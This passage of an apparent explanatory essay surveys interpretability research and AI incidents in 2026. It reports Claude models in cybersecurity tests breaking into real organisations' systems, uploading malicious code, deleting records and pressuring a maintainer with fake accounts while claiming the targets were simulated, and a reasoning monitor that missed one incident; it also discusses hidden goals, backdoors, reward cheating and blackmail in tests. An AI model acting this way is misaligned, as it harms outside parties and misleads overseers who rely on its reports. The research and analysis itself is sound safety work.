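This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. Two networks could in principle develop a private code that looks like gibberish, or like English with a different meaning. To prevent this, the researchers relied on the preliminary training and a penalty for moving too far from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing. An NLA that scores 0.7 also leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, and that part could include a goal that seldom affects the model.

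The method helped researchers find the cause of an unplanned fault. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers replaced vodka with champagne. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model wrote anything in it. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with untranslated replies.

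The NLA's output gave researchers a lead, and the training data then supplied evidence that did not depend on the NLA. However, the symptom was obvious and the researchers chose to publish this case, so it does not show how often the method would find the cause of a fault. The August 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, which tested tools systematically on ordinary models, found no benefit from reading activations.

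Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating the model from the March 2025 audit, which had a planted objective. These agents found the root cause more often than agents with other tools, and could succeed without access to the data that had taught the model its objective. The NLA had not been trained on that data either, unlike the SAE in the original audit, though the objective was still planted.

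### The Jacobian lens

NLAs need a lot of training, and their output depends on how two language models learn to use words. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, does not generate text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces it as a refinement of the logit lens, which reads an activation from the middle of a model as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens works badly in earlier layers because the model represents information differently there.

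A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. In this case, it records how much each number in the final layer would change if one slightly changed each number in an earlier layer. The researchers calculate these sensitivities on 1,000 prompts, including the effects on later tokens, and average them:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

This gives one matrix for each layer l. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's own final step, which turns activations into probabilities for words:

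lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

Here W is the table the model uses to score each token, "norm" rescales the activation, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

Averaging across prompts separates a direction's general tendency to make a word more likely from an effect specific to one prompt. If a direction raises the score for "fake" by 4 on one prompt and has no effect on the other 999, its average effect is 0.004. If it raises the score by 2 on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest, its average effect is 1, and "fake" is much more likely to appear in the list.

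When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it only counted. As it did, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts" and "consciousness", none of which appeared in the output. In alignment tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" when the model had written nothing similar. It also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

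The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens reads. The J-space is their name for the part of the model's activity that a few of these word directions can describe. When they suppressed it, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In some alignment tests, removing the directions for "fake" and "fictional" exposed hidden malicious tendencies, much as steering had in the earlier study of Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) adds that Claude can report what is in the J-space when asked, and is less able to report other internal activity.

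The evidence does not establish that complex planning has to pass through the J-space. If it had to, an inspector could concentrate on that small and fairly readable part of the model. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and the researchers think the lens captures the J-space's contents only approximately. The basic version of the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so a plan that needs a sentence to describe might appear as a few ordinary words. Its output is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

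Developers can also change what the lens shows. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so in this case they were influencing the model's behavior. But a reassuring word in the list could also reflect what a model has learned to say about itself, and researchers can only rule that out with an intervention of this kind.

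In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an extension by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. The original lens averages over token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also traces effects back through the layers differently and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like a colleague's preliminary experiments presented at a lab meeting.

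### Why a fluent description is hard to check

An NLA writes true and false statements in the same confident style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions can include plainly wrong claims about the input, which they call confabulations. For example, if a passage is about a historical dynasty, the NLA may name a king the passage never mentions.

In an example of planning in poetry, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" to complete as a rhyming couplet. At the end of the line, before the model had written anything, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". But the description also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", and a sentence about painting in a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

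The training objective helps explain why such details survive. Suppose an activation has length 1, the average activation is zero, and the general subject accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length. A description that conveys only the subject would score 0.90. If the verbalizer adds a false detail that moves the reconstruction by 0.1 in an unrelated direction, the score falls only to 0.89. Training would barely discourage the false detail, and the verbalizer had first been trained to write detailed summaries.

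Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur over several neighboring tokens, because those claims are more often true. This is sensible, but a safety investigation can depend on a detail that the theme leaves out, such as the difference between "the model is thinking about permission" and "the model knows that it lacks permission."

Readers can detect a confabulation about the prompt by reading the prompt, but a claim about what the model believes is harder to check. For claims about evaluation awareness, the researchers compared groups of inputs on which that awareness should differ. Suspicion of being tested appeared in the NLAs' output more often on evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. According to the blog monkfrom.earth, Anthropic found this suspicion on 26%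 of problems from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations.

This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to tests, but weaker evidence about any single description. The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer from the contents of an activation that a situation looks artificial, even if the target model had not inferred this.

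Interventions test the descriptions more directly. In the poetry example, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the NLA's description, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had captured something that affected the output. However, the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Editing a rhyme is also much easier than editing a belief, because anyone can see whether the rhyme has changed.

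### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain misbehavior that nobody had planted. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which it published on September 9, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve secret information from a target computer. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

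On July 30, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could reach was a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that Claude believed this. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Its researchers had meanwhile read the transcripts more closely, asked the models follow-up questions and analyzed their activations. They had also resampled the transcripts, restarting a model partway through, sometimes with altered evidence, to see whether it acted differently.

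| Model | What it did | What resampling showed | What its activations suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. | Weak evidence that its statements did not reflect its internal state |
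| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realized that they were real | In most reruns, it continued the attack | Weak evidence that it explained away evidence in order to continue |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like its fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorized the attack | No finding listed |

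The new assessment found biased reasoning and recklessness, and much of the evidence came from the model's behavior. When shown individual results from the incident without the preceding conversation, separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

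The tests did not settle whether Mythos 5 privately believed what it wrote, which was the question the activations were most relevant to. Anthropic concluded only that, in some cases, the model's statements might have been inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. This evidence is consistent with the model deceiving itself, hiding some doubt, or writing the most convenient explanation. The investigation also did not find a single root cause in the model's training.

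The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that check the chain of thought for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors designed to block harmful actions as they happen did catch the behavior reliably.

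Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. In a later simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those models always wrote first that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the figures to real situations.

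### The UK AI Security Institute incident

A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where testers had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs a model acted against real people or organizations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

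UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Anthropic and AISI published separate investigations on October 23. AISI's researchers worked from the model's behavior, its written reasoning and its answers to questions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the challenge in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

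A direct question was therefore enough to reveal that what Mythos 5 said about harm contradicted what it did. The contradiction does not show what the model was thinking when it attacked, because the question itself may have prompted it to consider the harm. Regardless of what the model was thinking, Järviniemi and colleagues advised testers to treat harmful actions as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

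### Anthropic's new priorities, December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to break models into understandable parts and explain how the parts interact, as in circuit tracing. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier. Anthropic's team still does basic research into how models think and how their training generalizes.

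Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Lindsey also described a more immediate and growing need to find out why models misbehave and to explain it publicly, citing both sets of cybersecurity incidents as examples. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also wanted to predict the effects of alignment training, which often changes a model's behavior only in narrow contexts.

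Another reason was that written reasoning was becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's update, warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. Nanda had argued in 2025 that a model probably has to write down intermediate steps on tasks at the limit of its ability. If models can do more in their activations, they can do more dangerous things before they need to write anything.

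A hypothetical example shows how this makes internal tools more valuable without making anyone safer. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning catches 80% of dangerous actions, and a tool for reading activations catches 40% of those the monitor misses. Together they catch 88%. If the monitor's rate falls to 50% and the tool still catches 40% of what the monitor misses, they catch 70%. The tool now catches 20 of every 100 dangerous actions instead of 8, but 30 go undetected instead of 12.

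According to Lindsey, methods that translate activations into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, which can check for misaligned thinking that a model does not write down. But Lindsey wrote that these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

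## Goodfire's claim that neurons are already readable, October 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the early evidence for superposition. If he is right, researchers can study a network's neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to untangle them. His view was much more hopeful than that of Lindsey, who two months later described a full account of a model's mechanisms as difficult. Cammarata called his argument a working hypothesis, and Goodfire published a follow-up technical paper in November.

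### The early evidence for superposition

Much of the original case for superposition came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as evidence that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

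A second example came from a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. If so, some later neuron should recover it from that combination of neurons, but Cammarata now reports that none does. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

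The network's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the network's design and the weak tools of the time. Using later improvements to the design, but the same model size and training data, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had coarser categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger version had neurons for specific cars. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the smaller versions should have mixed unrelated concepts instead.

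The size experiment is the best of these arguments because it tests something that superposition predicts. But InceptionV1 only classifies images, whereas a language model has to represent many rare facts, and rarity led the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to use superposition. Those networks still show that superposition can happen, but Cammarata disputes that it explains what researchers saw in larger networks.

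Even without superposition, single neurons may not be readable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives other reasons why a neuron might respond to several things. For example, a network could store two features in two neurons along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, but each feature changes the activity of both neurons. The claim that neurons in language models are readable therefore needs evidence beyond the absence of superposition.

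### Recursive generalization

Cammarata says most of the remaining neurons that seem to have several meanings result from "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron extends its range in small steps, each time to something close to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily conclude that the network had combined two unrelated things.

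A neuron would be easier to inspect if its meanings grew out of one another, because researchers who knew one meaning would have some idea where to look for the rest. Knowing one would not help them find the others if the meanings were an arbitrary mixture.

However, people can connect almost any two concepts through a few small associations. Watching a neuron acquire its meanings during training is better evidence than finding a connection between them afterward. Cammarata has done this for some neurons and writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

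### Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B

In many current language models, including the Qwen models that Goodfire studied, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the input to the layer of neurons, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The first factor works as a gate, and the second can be positive or negative. If g · x is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the activation a, to the residual stream, so these two activations push the stream in opposite directions. Each sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, is called a neuron pole, and a neuron's two poles can have different meanings.

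Cammarata gives these estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model, based on preliminary audits:

| What the pole does | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

In 2023, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the improvement, but the standard for calling a neuron interpretable also matters. The Anthropic ratings deliberately included weak activations, and Cammarata writes that his percentages depend heavily on how many weak activations are counted. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be considered one function or several.

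Cammarata cautions against treating the percentages as precise, and included them partly because early reviewers wanted a rough number. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, ran more systematic tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). In this "mixture of experts" model, the layers of neurons are split into separate blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

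In each layer, the team kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so most of the influence on any one token comes from a small share of the neurons. But even a 2.9% rise is significant, because loss falls slowly as training compute grows. For a model with a loss of 2, the rise would be 0.058. If each tenfold cut in compute adds 0.18 to the loss, as in the earlier illustration of SAE errors, the pruned model predicts about as well as one trained with half the compute.

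The team also traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar circuits into "modes", or distinct functions. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. A judge model that read a description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely involves a neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could undo. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

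The last result is impressive, but it shows only that a description includes something that strongly activates the neuron, and the description may still omit other things that do. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated meanings, and they describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes. A short description is most likely to leave out such rare responses, and Olah had worried about the rarely active parts of a model.

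### Support from research at Anthropic

Anthropic had done much to popularize SAEs, but research from the company soon supported the case for neurons as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes the word "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

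Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful for safety in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAEs had also usually done worse than linear probes. Unlike SAEs, neurons required no extra training.

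Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors. They used this comparison on models with planted backdoors and on models with emergent misalignment. In another case study, they examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how they hid it. A developer who had only asked these models questions could have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

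### Larger models need more neurons

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the pruning result on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them:

| Model family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
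|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of those neurons is the more relevant measure for explaining a model's behavior, because each one may be part of the explanation.

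The group also found that Goodfire's 92.2% figure excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which processes every token and which Goodfire had not pruned. With that expert included, the pruned model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss. The model still used its neurons sparsely, but less so than Goodfire's figure suggests. The group plans to test Cammarata's claim that about 90% of poles have one main function, but has not yet done so.

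### Labels and explanations

Researchers were divided over the essay. Some called it the most important AI paper of the year or a major moment in the history of science. Chris Potts of Stanford, who has defended interpretability research against general skepticism, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

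Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a person can know what most of the parts respond to without knowing how they work together. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token could form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers have to find the ones that do, and Tigges and colleagues have begun by tracing the circuits around individual neurons. inneratom-ai also credits the research organization Transluce with showing in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can account for a model's behavior.

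Another objection concerns the texts on which Goodfire tested its descriptions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but argued that an explanation is most valuable if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt, and checking whether an explanation predicts behavior better than reading the prompt does. SAEs and two newer tools had failed a similar check when Karvonen and colleagues studied ordinary models. A neuron description that works on ordinary text could fail on a jailbreak, and a hidden goal might become active only in circumstances missing from the test data.

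### OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, which led OpenAI to take an interest in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during this period. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition.

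On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organizations that would work inside the company, along with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

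Mowshowitz welcomed the extra work on interpretability but thought it looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is closer to diagnosis than to verification. Apollo's task is to judge whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and it will publish its conclusions in two reports. Goodfire's role also carries a risk that Yudkowsky had described. If OpenAI adjusts its training whenever Goodfire finds something worrying, it may end up selecting for models in which Goodfire's tools detect nothing.

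### What readable neurons would add to verification

If Cammarata is right, the first step of enumerative safety, making a complete list of a model's parts, would benefit most. Unlike an SAE's dictionary, which leaves some concepts out, a model's neurons are an exact list that already exists.

In the earlier invented example, an inspection based on an SAE found 43% of hidden goals, and a clean result lowered a 10% risk to 5.9%. If every hidden goal were instead visible in at least one neuron, so that none was missing from the list, and the chances of the other two failures stayed the same, the inspection would find 72% of hidden goals and a clean result would lower the risk to 3.0%.

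That would be an improvement, but the supposition is generous. A goal could be spread over many neurons that each look harmless, which was Segerie's objection to checking features one by one. The largest Gemma 3 model also has about 1.3 million neurons, so if 2–4% of its poles were unexplained, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, there would be roughly 50,000 to 110,000 poles that nobody understands. AI agents could work through these much faster than people, and Goodfire already uses agents to write its descriptions, but someone would still have to check the agents' work.

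Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's hint because of its attention patterns, so a correct label for every neuron would not have explained why it did.

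## How researchers' estimates of verifiability moved

Between 2023 and 2026, several prominent researchers said publicly that they had become either more or less hopeful about interpretability or about AI risk. Most of their statements concern one of three different questions: how much of a model people can understand, how reliably they can detect deception, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

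Any of these can change without the others. A linear probe can detect a harmful request even if nobody knows how the model represents it, so detection can improve without much progress in understanding. The risk of catastrophe also depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive. If only a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could take over, then

P(takeover) = P(superintelligence) × P(takeover | superintelligence)

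Suppose that better tools cut the chance of takeover, if superintelligence is built, from 30% to 20%, while faster progress doubles the chance of superintelligence within some period from 1/6 to 1/3. The overall risk of takeover in that period still rises from 5% to 6.7%. A higher estimate of catastrophe is therefore not, on its own, evidence that researchers are disappointed with interpretability.

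### Neel Nanda's account

Nanda described his change of mind in detail in an interview with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025 and published in September. He summarized the change as going "from idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". The recording took place two months after Nanda's post on deceptive AI and several months before Google DeepMind announced its pragmatic strategy.

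When Nanda entered the field four or five years earlier, he had always heard that neural networks were inscrutable. Olah's work on image models, which had found neurons for curves and one for Donald Trump, suggested otherwise. Nanda then studied a small model trained on modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. He examined its weights and found that it solved the problem with trigonometry and Fourier transforms, which describe numbers as combinations of waves. He began to think researchers might be able to understand everything important in a model. He still saw a good chance of failure, but thought success would matter enough to justify trying.

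By 2025 he no longer saw a realistic way for the attempt to succeed, though he still thought it had been worthwhile. His main reason was that models are messy. When someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, it probably looks up the fact, but it may also associate the word "Jordan" with basketball, favor basketball because it is a common sport, and favor English words because the question is in English. A full explanation of how the model answers even this easy question would have to cover all these influences.

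Nanda had also learned how easily researchers accept a wrong explanation. He supervised a study of how tiny networks perform a mathematical task called group composition. The team found what looked like good evidence for his hypothesis and published it. A second paper showed the explanation missed several important things, and a third found gaps in both.

He also lowered his estimate of SAEs, from a possible "game changer" to a fairly useful tool. His team had used about as much computing power for its public collection of SAEs as it takes to train GPT-3. But he became more hopeful about linear probes, which had detected harmful requests better than he had expected any technique to. He also praised Anthropic's March 2025 audit, in which, by his account, a team with an SAE won.

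Nanda became less optimistic about understanding models and more optimistic about detecting known problems. He noted that people have had little opportunity to try to defeat probes in real use, which leaves an important gap in the evidence for them. He also stopped expecting interpretability, or anything else, to guarantee that a model is not deceptive, which he compared to guaranteeing that a particular person will never betray you. He proposed using a portfolio of imperfect tools instead.

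In his words, he went from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". His overall expectations of the field may not have fallen. To use invented numbers, a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 points has an expected value of 5, while a 70% chance of a benefit worth 10 has an expected value of 7. Someone can therefore give up on verification and still want more interpretability research.

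Nanda described several arguments from researchers who drew different conclusions from the same results. Some expect to understand enough of a model that the remainder will not matter. Others doubt this, but think that aiming for full understanding is the best way to invent useful tools, as it was with SAEs. A third group argues that a method that performs worse than simple alternatives today could outperform them in two years. Nanda called this position "kind of unfalsifiable", though possibly true.

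He also noted that people who valued SAEs only for discovering unknown concepts should be much happier with the results than people who expected SAEs to help with everything. How much a result changes someone's mind therefore depends partly on what they had hoped for.

### Chris Olah and Dario Amodei

Olah became more hopeful about overcoming superposition. In May 2023, he described what interpretability might achieve if researchers could first overcome this obstacle. In July 2024, he wrote in a set of Anthropic research notes that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem, but that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. He credited the dictionary learning papers, including those by Bricken, Cunningham, Templeton, Gao and their colleagues.

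Olah now saw five further hurdles, and after them the work of understanding a network. He still found "a lot of cause for optimism". Superposition had often made other problems hard to investigate, but researchers could work on the five new hurdles in parallel.

In another note in the same set, Olah described a possible limit to this progress. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but Claude also knew about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed there were at least 100 such places per neighborhood. This suggested that the model had at least 100 times as many features as the roughly 13 million Anthropic had found, or over a billion. He compared the missing features to dark matter. He wrote that without a major breakthrough, it might be effectively impossible to find features rarer than some level.

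Both notes are about how much of a model people can understand. The obstacle Olah had feared most had become less serious, but a complete list of features, which enumerative safety requires, looked very far away.

In April 2025, Amodei wrote that the goal of an MRI for AI had "often felt very distant", but that multiple recent interpretability breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. A month earlier, interpretability results had made Google DeepMind's team less optimistic about sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

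Amodei was weighing evidence from circuit tracing and the March audit, while the Google DeepMind team was weighing comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. By December 2025, the team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks.

A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. A team's decision to change its own work is stronger evidence of its views than a general statement about the field, because the team has to give something up. But Lindsey also cited a growing need to investigate misbehavior, so the decision doesn't show how far anyone had lowered their estimate of how well models can be understood.

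### Evan Hubinger and Jan Leike

Two Anthropic researchers have published before-and-after statements about alignment that depend much less on interpretability. In early 2024, Evan Hubinger, who led the sleeper agent experiment, gave a presentation that estimated how likely each of three sources of misalignment was to become a catastrophic problem. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, revisited these estimates in November 2025:

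| Source of misalignment | Early 2024 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text (pretraining) produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | No new figure |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the world selects for misaligned agents | 20–25% | No new figure, but still the most concerning |

He lowered the first figure because, as he and his coauthors had expected in 2023, models had remained predictors rather than agents even when developers scaled up pretraining. If one takes the midpoint of each range, treats the three problems as independent and leaves the other two figures unchanged, the chance of at least one catastrophic problem falls only from about 37% to 34%.

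Hubinger considered current models "pretty well aligned" but thought they provided little evidence about the hard cases. The misaligned personas that researchers had found were easy to catch because their misaligned reasoning appeared in the chain of thought and testers could elicit their behavior with invented scenarios. Hubinger expected later misaligned personas to be harder to detect.

This was also his reason for wanting more interpretability. He argued that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly but will not clearly be better at "not thinking about that when doing so". Monitoring behavior should therefore become harder as models improve, but monitoring their internals might not. He had already argued in 2023 that good safety evaluations would probably require interpretability, so his view on this question seems to have changed little. His argument is about what interpretability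 tools could do in the future, and he does not claim that they can already detect a well-hidden goal.

Jan Leike's view changed direction twice. In 2023, when he was head of alignment at OpenAI, he told 80,000 Hours in an interview that his team's plan was "pretty likely" to work, partly because he thought checking work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. By early 2025, after moving to Anthropic, he was "getting pretty nervous". Models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and deceiving people in evaluations, and he wrote an internal memo about it.

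In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (January 2026) wrote that the memo "didn't age well" and that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic's automated auditor had found Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more aligned than the models released four months before it, and Claude Opus 4.5 more aligned still. Simple changes to the training data had also proved very effective, with one set reducing behavior such as blackmail in test scenarios to almost zero.

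Anthropic used interpretability methods, which examine a model's internals, to estimate how much evaluation awareness had improved the audit scores. Leike's best guess was that the effect was fairly small. This made the scores more credible, but he gave the scores themselves and the simple fixes as his reasons for optimism.

Leike called automated auditing "very imperfect", and the break-ins of 2026, whose severity Anthropic's audits had not indicated, support the caution.

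Hubinger and Leike disagreed less than the titles of their two essays suggest. Both thought that developers were managing current models fairly well, but that alignment was unsolved for models whose actions people can no longer understand.

### Estimates of catastrophe

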